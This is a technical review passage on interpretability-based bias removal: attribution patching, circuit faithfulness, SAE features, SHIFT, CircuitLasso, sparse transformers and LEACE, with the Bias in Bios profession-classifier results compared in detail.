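Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every component, which is too slow when there are many thousands. Attribution patching estimates the effect from the slope of the output instead:

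$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

One backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training, gives the slope for every component. The whole model therefore needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

The estimate is exact if the output is a linear function of the activation, but it can be far off if the slope changes between $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{patch}}$. A more expensive version, based on integrated gradients, averages the slope at $N$ points along the way:

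$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = a_{\text{patch}} + \frac{k}{N}(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{patch}})}\right)(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, both have strength 2 on Nancy Lee's biography, and the log-odds of "nurse" are $m = 3a - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + 1.25b$. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the log-odds by 4. Attribution patching uses the slope at $a = 2$, which is $3 - 2 = 1$, so it predicts a drop of $2 \times 1 = 2$. Averaging the slope over ten points, $a = 0, 0.2, \dots, 1.8$, gives 2.1 and a predicted drop of 4.2.

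| Feature | True effect of ablation | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | −4 | −2 | −4.2 |
| $b$ | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Attribution patching ranks $b$ above $a$, although $a$ matters more. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first block of neurons and the early residual stream. They used integrated gradients with ten points, which was practical because the model is small.

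In the last step, the researcher builds the circuit by averaging each component's effect over many examples and keeping the components whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. The researcher selects the connections between components in the same way. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit. Some other discovery methods remove connections one at a time and restore those that matter, while others use gradient descent to learn which connections to keep.

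### Faithfulness

To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Let $m(C)$ be the average of the metric when only the circuit $C$ runs normally and every other component stays at its mean. Let $m(M)$ be the average for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the average with every component ablated. Faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

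If the average log-odds are 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3 in the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the score can exceed 1, because a circuit can outperform the full model, and can also fall below 0.

A high faithfulness score shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. A circuit edit instead ablates components in the circuit and keeps the rest. The more relevant test for editing is therefore circuit completeness, measured as the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit.

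The score also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. Many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections that the discovery method rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

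### Heads, neurons and features

Circuits can consist of large or small units. Early circuits, such as the one with 26 heads in GPT-2 small, consisted of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, which are few enough to test one by one. Editing such large units is imprecise, because a head that moves gender from "She" to a later token may also move other information. Single neurons are smaller, but they usually mix several meanings.

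SAE features are meant to solve this problem. The SAE computes their strengths from the activation as $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c})$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Training minimises

$$\|\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|.$$

The first term penalises the reconstruction error, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. Marks and colleagues used a dictionary with 64 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions, which leaves room for narrow features.

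Marks and colleagues treat the error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ as a separate component with its own indirect effect, so their analysis includes its contribution. But the error has as many dimensions as the activation, and nobody knows what it represents. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed, so the errors have to be kept. Any gender information in the errors therefore survives an edit to the features.

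Even so, circuits made of features were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. For choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Marks and colleagues warn that this faithfulness comparison is not quite fair, because one error term can carry far more information than one neuron. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuit destroyed the ability, while it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. Hired raters also found features easier to interpret than neurons.

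### SHIFT

SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) uses such a circuit to edit a classifier. Marks and colleagues designed it for cases where the concept can't be separated from the task using the training data. They trained an occupation classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted occupation perfectly. An eraser such as LEACE would fail if fitted only to this data, because erasing gender would also erase occupation.

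SHIFT avoids the problem by having a person judge what each feature represents. It has four steps:

1. **Find the circuit.** Compute the indirect effect of every feature and error term on the classifier's loss, and keep the largest. The circuit for the occupation classifier contained 67 features.
2. **Inspect the features.** For each one, look at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the words whose probability changes most when it is ablated. Then judge whether it is relevant to the task.
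3. **Ablate the irrelevant features.** Marks and colleagues set 55 of the 67 to zero.
4. **Retrain, if needed.** Ablation can also hurt the intended task, so the classifier can be trained further on the same data with the ablations in place.

The procedure made the classifier depend far less on gender. It needs no gender labels, and nobody has to know in advance that gender is the problem, but a person must be able to recognise what a feature represents. When Marks and colleagues tried the same steps with neurons, they gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

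The circuit in step 1 is for naming the occupation. A feature that represents gender but has little effect on this classifier would never appear on the list, so SHIFT would not remove it.

### Finding circuits by regression

Computing indirect effects for a large model takes many forward and backward passes. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace them with a regression. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model on a set of texts and records the activations. It then predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components:

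$$\hat{\mathbf{A}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{A}} \|\mathbf{X} - \mathbf{A}^\top \mathbf{X}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |A_{ij}|.$$

Each row of $\mathbf{X}$ holds one component's activations across all the texts. The penalty $\lambda$ sets most coefficients to zero, and a nonzero $A_{ij}$ counts as a connection from component $i$ to component $j$. Later components cannot influence earlier ones, so the coefficients for those connections are fixed at zero. The method needs no interventions and no backward passes through the model.

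Yin and colleagues first tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose true circuits are known. They counted each connection that differed from the true circuit as an error. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors in 16.3 seconds, compared with 2.98 errors in 49.1 seconds for a method based on integrated gradients.

The time saving was larger for the occupation classifier. Excluding the time a person spends inspecting features, SHIFT took 257.6 seconds on Pythia-70M and CircuitLasso took 36.5. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, the times were 908.4 and 107.4 seconds. CircuitLasso debiased the classifier about as well as SHIFT. For this test, however, it regressed the occupation on the features at a single layer instead of tracing a circuit through several layers. It then ranked the features by the size of their coefficients, and a person picked out the ones related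 to gender, as in SHIFT.

The method is fast, but its coefficients measure only association. In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues found a connection from features for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". They call the connection spurious and suspect that hunger and thirst simply occur together with "-self" words in the training text. They also caution against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects.

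### Models with mostly zero weights

SAEs add a second network to explain a model that wasn't designed to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model itself. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

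The researchers looked for circuits on 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Their pruning method learns an on/off switch for every neuron and channel, and searches for the smallest set that still performs the task. It holds everything switched off at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that value to the end of the string.

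Two further tests support these circuits. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. Gao and colleagues also used one circuit to predict a mistake by the full model. The circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the full model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

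A 2026 replication was less favourable to the pruning method. It trained sparse models on simple English stories, and one of its tasks was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as Gao and colleagues had reported. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to choose "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with roughly 10 for the real one.

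The replication also checked whether pruned circuits behave like the full model on new inputs. A second task required the model to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Every example used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model did not rely on this shortcut, since it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both people had the same gender. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero in these cases.

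This is probably because pruning searches for any subset of nodes that gives the right answers. With thousands of nodes to choose from, it can find a subset that works only because the other nodes are missing. The replication mostly set pruned nodes to zero instead of to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. This gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their ablation test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. This criticism applies less to SHIFT, which ranks features by their effects in the otherwise intact model and doesn't search for a subset that performs well alone.

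The dispute is about pruning, and there is separate evidence that sparse training makes models easier to interpret. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ablated single weights and had a language model write a rule for where each weight matters. They accepted a rule if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three quarters of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most a quarter. By their strictest count, the share of nonzero weights that passed was 15% in the model from Gao and colleagues, 9.6% in a sparse model trained on stories, 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70M.

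Sparse training is unlikely to help anyone edit a leading model soon. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

### Four premises

The case for removing a concept with a circuit edit rests on four premises:

1. The model's use of the concept runs through few components.
2. Those components do little else.
3. The discovery method names the right ones.
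4. Disabling them removes the concept and does not merely hide it.

The small circuits for verb agreement support the claim that few components are involved, at least for a narrow behaviour in a small model. Gender affects pronouns, names, titles, kinship terms and stereotypes, so it may involve many more components.

How much else the edited components do varies between models. In *GKnow*, ablating 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to target stereotypes also weakened factual gender. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) studies unlearning, which means training a model to forget chosen material. For each of the three algorithms tested, with the data held fixed, models with more separate representations lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

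Even if an edit disables the right components, earlier layers still compute the concept, and other components may take over its use. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. Some heads are largely inactive until the heads that normally do the job are ablated, and then they restore the behaviour. Further training might also lead other components to use the concept again.

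### Do discovery methods find the right components?

The best-known challenge to the third premise comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which used causal tracing to study facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. The model seems to carry the fact in the layers where restoring the activations brings back most of that probability.

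If tracing finds the layers that store a fact, those layers should also be the best place to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts with ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one layer to give a new answer. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits worked slightly worse for the facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful when the goal was to erase a fact instead of replacing it. Across every editing method and goal they tried, it explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

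They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model stores at another. Later work on unlearning is consistent with this. *SoK* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of a model removed knowledge just as effectively as changing the regions that localization had picked. *LACUNA* (2026) argues that such tests have no known correct answer to compare against, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. It therefore fixes the storage location before training the model on the data.

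These results count against using localization to decide which weights to rewrite. They are weaker evidence against circuit edits, because rewriting a layer can add a new signal that overrides the old one, while ablation can only remove a signal. Many circuits are also found by ablation, so researchers who have measured the effect of ablating a component already know what that part of the edit will do to the chosen output, at least on similar inputs.

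Circuit edits depend more on whether the score used to select features predicts the effect of ablating them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that scores based only on observed activations and outputs generally cannot predict this effect. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are always equal, and the model uses only the second. A probe trained on the first will predict the output perfectly, but changing the first has no effect on the output. We can tell which coordinate the model uses from the gradient, but not from the observed data.

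They tested this on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as recalling capitals and simple addition. They predicted how ablating each feature would change the probability of the right answer, then ablated it. Where ablation had an effect, a gradient estimate of the kind used in attribution patching predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe did so in only 17% to 35% of cases. The probe's figures are below 50% partly because it was applied only to the last token, so it predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens, and those predictions counted as wrong.

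The choice of score also changed which features were selected. Sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by probe coefficients. This supports the way SHIFT selects features. It also raises the question of whether CircuitLasso selects features with smaller effects, because its coefficients come from observed activations alone. Guo and colleagues did not test it. Any such problem should be small when a linear classifier takes the features directly as input, because its weights then give the effect of ablating each one. It could be larger when many nonlinear layers lie between the features and the classifier.

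Gradient scores describe small changes best, and in these experiments they became unreliable when features were pushed far beyond their usual strength. They also don't show whether features outside the selected set could support the behaviour.

The circuit found for a task is often not the only one that can perform it. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each chose the right name every time with the rest of the model's connections set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections found in either circuit.

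Removing either circuit from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. An editor could therefore disable this ability by removing either circuit, but the two edits would disable almost entirely different connections and could have different side effects. Finding a faithful circuit does not show that its components are the only place to intervene, or the best one.

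Some of the variation between circuits comes from the discovery procedure. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits differed even between extractions that used words of similar frequency. Yet in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. The researchers recommend repeating the extraction and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

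How similar two circuits appear also depends on how researchers compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared a dense and a sparse transformer trained to predict steps in proofs. The two models appeared to use many of the same attention heads when a fixed rule decided between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when the choice was random. The overlap for groups of connections was low throughout.

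A circuit can also be right for the examples used to find it but miss other uses of the same concept. Rai and colleagues made several versions of four standard tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each version in up to three models. They then tested pairs of circuits on each other's examples. Both circuits worked about as well as the ones found for those examples in only 43 of 136 pairs. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B had to recall which object was in a given box, the circuit found for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 for that object but only 0.27 for the eighth.

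None of their tasks concerned gender, but the same problem could arise with it. A circuit found from sentences with "she" might not include the components that handle "Mrs" or "sister", and an edit based on it would leave those uses of gender intact. Pooling examples of all these words may help the circuit cover more of them, since Rai and colleagues found that one circuit can contain the components of two mechanisms and remain faithful to both. The editor could not tell from the faithfulness score that the circuit combined two mechanisms, so they would still need to test the edit separately on each kind of sentence.

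## Removing gender from a profession classifier

Bias in Bios is the closest thing to a common test for linear erasure and circuit editing. The LEACE experiment used BERT, and the SHIFT experiment used Pythia-70M. Both methods made the classifier depend much less on gender, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to show which method works better.

### LEACE on BERT

For *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues ran each biography through BERT without changing its weights and kept the last-layer activation at the special token that BERT places at the start of every text. After LEACE erased gender from these activations, a logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close to this result but took roughly a hundred times as long.

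They then measured how the edit affected a logistic regression that predicts profession. Their measure of bias compares how often the classifier recognises women and men who work in the same profession $y$:

$$\mathrm{GAP}_y = \Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid y, \text{woman}) - \Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid y, \text{man}).$$

For surgeons, the gap was −0.165 in the word-based classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues built. Belrose and colleagues combine the gaps for all professions $C$ into a root mean square:

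$$\mathrm{GAP}^{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C} \mathrm{GAP}_y^2}.$$

Squaring keeps a gap in favour of women in nursing from cancelling a gap in favour of men in surgery.

| Profession classifier on BERT | Accuracy | Gap (RMS) |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

LEACE more than halved the classifier's gender gap and lowered its accuracy by two points. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392, so the remaining gaps still tended to follow the stereotype.

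The last row shows what happened when Belrose and colleagues fitted a new classifier to the erased activations. It regained 0.8 points of accuracy but lost about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. The paper also describes the classifier in the middle row as fitted to erased activations, but since it reports a separate refit, that row most likely shows the original classifier running on edited inputs. A recruiter who uses LEACE would therefore do better to keep the old classifier than to train a new one. Orgad and colleagues similarly found that a new classification layer in RoBERTa brought back most of the bias that balanced training had removed.

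The gap can rise even though LEACE's guarantee holds, because the guarantee applies to women and men pooled across all professions, while the gap compares them within a single profession. This is the subgroup problem that He and colleagues proved for pairs of associated labels. An eraser that keeps the professions distinguishable can leave a gender difference within them, which a refitted classifier can use.

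### SHIFT on Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues trained their classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, but tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a logistic regression on activations from Pythia-70M's second-to-last layer, averaged over the tokens in each biography.

The results include three figures for each classifier. Profession accuracy is the share of correct answers on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is the share of answers that match the person's gender under the pairing in the training set, where women are nurses and men are professors. A classifier that uses only gender would score 100% on gender and 50% on profession, while a perfect profession classifier would score 50% on gender and 100% on profession. The third figure is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations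 of gender and profession.

| Classifier on Pythia-70M | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
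| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender and profession point to the same label for male professors and female nurses, and they conflict for the other half of the test set. The original classifier's accuracy of 61.9% on profession and 87.4% on gender implies that it identified profession correctly about 99% of the time where the two cues agree and 24.5% where they conflict. After SHIFT, those figures are 92.5% and 84.5%. The edit lowered accuracy by about seven points where the cues agree and raised it by 60 where they conflict.

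Most of the 55 features that SHIFT ablated were simple. Many of the 67 features in the circuit just detect gendered pronouns or names. One ablated feature responds to female-related words in biographies of women and makes the words "husband" and "née" more likely. Marks and colleagues kept a feature that responds to "nurse" and "RN", and another that responds to passages about science and academia.

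The comparisons in the table help explain SHIFT's success. The features that Marks and colleagues picked by hand gave the same accuracy as features selected using labels from the balanced set. Ablating the same number of neurons worked much worse, even when those labels were used to select them. Concept bottleneck probing is a simpler alternative that needs neither an SAE nor a circuit. It scores each biography by its similarity to 20 words related to the two professions, such as "triage", "hospital", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trains a classifier on those scores. This removed most of the bias, though less than SHIFT did.

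Retraining changed only the final linear classifier and used the same biased biographies. Gender was still a perfect predictor in that data, so the new classifier could have gone back to using it if the edited activations had made that easy. Gender accuracy instead fell slightly further, from 54% to 52%. This result is better than LEACE's on BERT, where refitting restored much of the gap. It does not prove that the gender information was gone, because profession may have become the easier cue to learn.

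### Larger models

Yin and colleagues report the same test on larger models in their evaluation of CircuitLasso. Marks and colleagues had already applied SHIFT to Gemma-2-2B, and Yin and colleagues added Gemma-2-9B. Their comparison includes sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a small number of SAE features.

| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gemma-2-2B: worst group | Gemma-2-9B: profession | Gemma-2-9B: worst group |
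|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Sparse probing | 90.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

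Without retraining, SHIFT gained only three to six points over the biased classifier and stayed far below both simple baselines. It removed most of the classifier's dependence on gender, with gender accuracy falling from 79.5% to 51.6% on the 2B model and from 78.2% to 52.8% on the 9B model, but it also made the classifier worse at telling the professions apart.

Retraining only the final classifier raised accuracy to 94.2% and 96.0%, so the edited activations still contained information about profession. The loss of accuracy seems to come from a mismatch between the old classifier and the edited activations. Setting a feature to zero removes both its average contribution to the classifier's score and its variation from person to person. Removing the average shifts everyone's score in the same direction, which can push many people across the threshold into one profession. The results on Gemma-2-2B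 are consistent with this explanation, since accuracy was only 43.7% for one group, compared with an average of 72.8%. Mean ablation might avoid part of the loss, because it keeps the average contribution.

Concept bottleneck probing and sparse probing both train their classifier on inputs that already lack the unwanted information, so the fair comparison is with the retrained versions of SHIFT and CircuitLasso. Retrained SHIFT beat sparse probing by 9 points on Pythia-70M, where sparse probing reached 84.0%, but only by about 4 on Gemma-2-2B and 1 on Gemma-2-9B. On the largest model, every method came within about a point of the classifier trained on balanced data, so a careful feature edit could do little better than a list of 20 words.

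CircuitLasso scored slightly higher than SHIFT throughout, including on Pythia-70M, where it reached 90.5% before retraining and 94.2% after. Yin and colleagues attribute this to finer control over the features, not to better circuit discovery. They feed the edited features straight into the classifier, while SHIFT converts them back into activations, which still include the SAE's reconstruction error.

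The gender and worst-group figures call for some caution. Yin and colleagues describe gender accuracy as a measure of how well gender can be predicted from the classifier's representation, which is different from how often its answers match gender. Some published figures are also inconsistent if profession, gender and worst-group accuracy all describe one set of answers on four equal groups. In that case, CircuitLasso's respective scores of 90.5%, 50.1% and 75.8% on Pythia-70M would require more than 100% accuracy for one group, as would the scores from the original SHIFT comparison that chose 55 features with balanced labels.

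### Why the LEACE and SHIFT results are not comparable

It is tempting to set LEACE's two-point loss of accuracy beside SHIFT's 27-point gain, but almost nothing about the experiments matches.

| | LEACE experiment | SHIFT experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT | Pythia-70M |
| Activation | One token, last layer | Average over tokens, second-to-last layer |
| Professions | All those in Bias in Bios | Professor and nurse |
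| Gender and profession in training | Associated | Identical |
| Information used for the edit | Gender labels | Profession labels and a person's judgement of features |
| Measure of bias | Gap in true positive rates | Gender accuracy and worst group |

The results are still hard to compare after conversion to a similar measure. On SHIFT's balanced test set, a gender accuracy of $G$ corresponds to an average gap in true positive rates of $2G - 1$, counted in the direction of the stereotype. The original classifier's gap was therefore about 0.75. SHIFT reduced it to 0.08, and retraining reduced it to 0.04. On BERT, the gap started at 0.198, fell to 0.084, and rose to 0.158 after refitting. SHIFT's gap is a plain average, while BERT's is a root mean square. SHIFT also started from a gap almost four times as large, because gender predicted the labels in its training data as well as profession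 did. Its classifier also had to separate only two professions, which have very different vocabularies.

A proper comparison would apply both edits to the same activations and test them on the same biographies. Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE only with other linear erasers. Neither Marks and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues used LEACE as a baseline.

### What LEACE would erase from SHIFT's training set

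Running LEACE on SHIFT's training set would not be a fair comparison either, because the eraser could not tell gender from profession. Let $z$ be the gender label and $y$ the profession label. In this data the two labels are the same column of numbers, so their covariances with the activations are also the same:

$$\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{XZ} = \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{XY}.$$

The condition for guarding gender, $\mathbf{P}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{XZ} = \mathbf{0}$, then also implies $\mathbf{P}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{XY} = \mathbf{0}$, so any linear eraser that hides gender in this data also hides profession. A logistic regression trained to convergence on the erased biographies would predict the same profession for every biography and score 50% on the balanced test set.

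The eraser would also fail to remove gender from other biographies. Suppose activations have two coordinates. Gender shifts the first by ±1 and profession shifts the second by ±1, and all other variation is equal and uncorrelated in the two coordinates. In SHIFT's training set, the class means differ along $(1, 1)$, so LEACE deletes that direction. In a balanced set, women and men differ only along $(1, 0)$, so LEACE would need to delete that direction, and deleting $(1, 1)$ leaves part of the gender difference in place.

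| Group | Mean before erasure | Eraser fitted to SHIFT's training set | Eraser fitted to balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | $(-1, -1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, -1)$ |
| Female nurses | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Male nurses | $(-1, 1)$ | $(-1, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Female professors | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, -1)$ | $(0, -1)$ |

The eraser fitted to SHIFT's training set makes male professors and female nurses indistinguishable on average but leaves female professors and male nurses unchanged. On a balanced test set, women would then average $(0.5, -0.5)$ and men $(-0.5, 0.5)$, so a linear probe could still detect gender. Professors would have the same average as women, and nurses the same average as men.

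The eraser fitted to balanced data removes gender and leaves profession intact. In this idealised case, someone could then train the profession classifier even on SHIFT's biased biographies. Male professors would average $(0, -1)$ and female nurses $(0, 1)$, so profession would be the only difference left to learn.

The balanced eraser needs gender labels for a sample that includes male nurses and female professors, which Marks and colleagues assume are unavailable. This assumption is artificial for gender, because a program can extract the labels in Bias in Bios from pronouns. It is more realistic when the examples of each class come from a different source, or when nobody has yet noticed the unwanted cue. Marks and colleagues also have in mind AI systems trained on human feedback, where an overseer's approval and desirable behaviour may predict the reward equally well in all the available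 data. LEACE could not separate the two, but a person inspecting features might be able to.

### Would deleting gendered words do as well?

A 2025 critique argued that Bias in Bios is too easy a test to show that SHIFT is useful. Ten of the 55 ablated features belong to the SAE at the embedding, the step that turns each token into a vector before the first layer. The model has not yet combined information from different tokens there, so an embedding feature can respond only to the token itself. Ablating one is much like deleting certain words from the text.

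Ablating only those ten embedding features raised average profession accuracy to 85.6% and worst-group accuracy to 72.3%, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% on average but 58.5% for the worst group. Ablating the ten embedding features thus achieves about nine tenths of SHIFT's gain in average accuracy. Ablating the other 45 achieves almost as much, so the effects of the two sets largely overlap, and the embedding features have an advantage mainly in the worst group.

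Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had found nearly the same pattern in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, with 86% for the embedding features, 84% for the later ones, and 88% for both. They also reached 90% with a single SAE at layer 4, using a newer design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. An edit can therefore succeed well above the embedding, although the features there may still detect individual words.

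The critique then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's layer 1, which reached 93.7% accuracy on average and 89.2% for the worst group. These figures match SHIFT after retraining, but the method requires no SAE, circuit or human inspection of features. At layer 4, which SHIFT's classifier used, word deletion gave only 86.5%. A classifier trained only on a different model's embeddings reached 92.7%, so this task hardly needs a language model.

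Deleting gendered words can stop a classifier from relying on gender, even though De-Arteaga and colleagues found that other clues to gender remain in the text. Those clues are probably weaker than the vocabulary of nursing and academia, and a classifier trained to distinguish nurses from professors will tend to use the stronger clues.

Samuel Marks agreed with the main criticism but distinguished whether SHIFT works as intended from whether it beats simpler methods. SHIFT could have failed by leaving enough gender information for the classifier to relearn the same shortcut, but the experiment showed that it did not fail in this way. However, it does not beat simpler methods on this task.

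Marks also worried that if SHIFT succeeded only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, it might fail wherever word deletion fails. Marks considered the results without embedding features very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally, and thought only tests on other tasks could settle the matter. Unlike word deletion, however, SHIFT can reveal a shortcut nobody had suspected.

### A benchmark built on SHIFT

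Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs. If an SAE represents gender and profession with separate features, ablating the gender features should remove the bias without harming the classifier's ability to predict profession. The size of the improvement, which they call the spurious correlation removal score, could then measure the quality of the SAE.

The test starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as male professors and female nurses. It then ranks the SAE's features by

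$$I = (\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{p})\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}}),$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's direction, $\mathbf{p}$ is the weight vector of the classifier, and the second bracket is the difference in the feature's average strength between the two classes. A feature ranks high if it differs between the classes and the classifier responds to it. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, takes the place of the person who judges which features are irrelevant to the task. A faster version skips the judge and ranks features with a probe trained to predict the unwanted concept directly.

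After ablating a chosen number of features, the test computes

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. For the original SHIFT experiment the score would be $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or about 0.86.

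The language model's judgements agreed only moderately with human labels, scoring 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This is less of a problem because SAEs that scored well with the judge also tended to score well without it, with a correlation of 0.81. Karvonen and colleagues also applied the test to a second pair of professions, architects and journalists, and to Amazon reviews, where the two concepts are product category and whether the review is positive.

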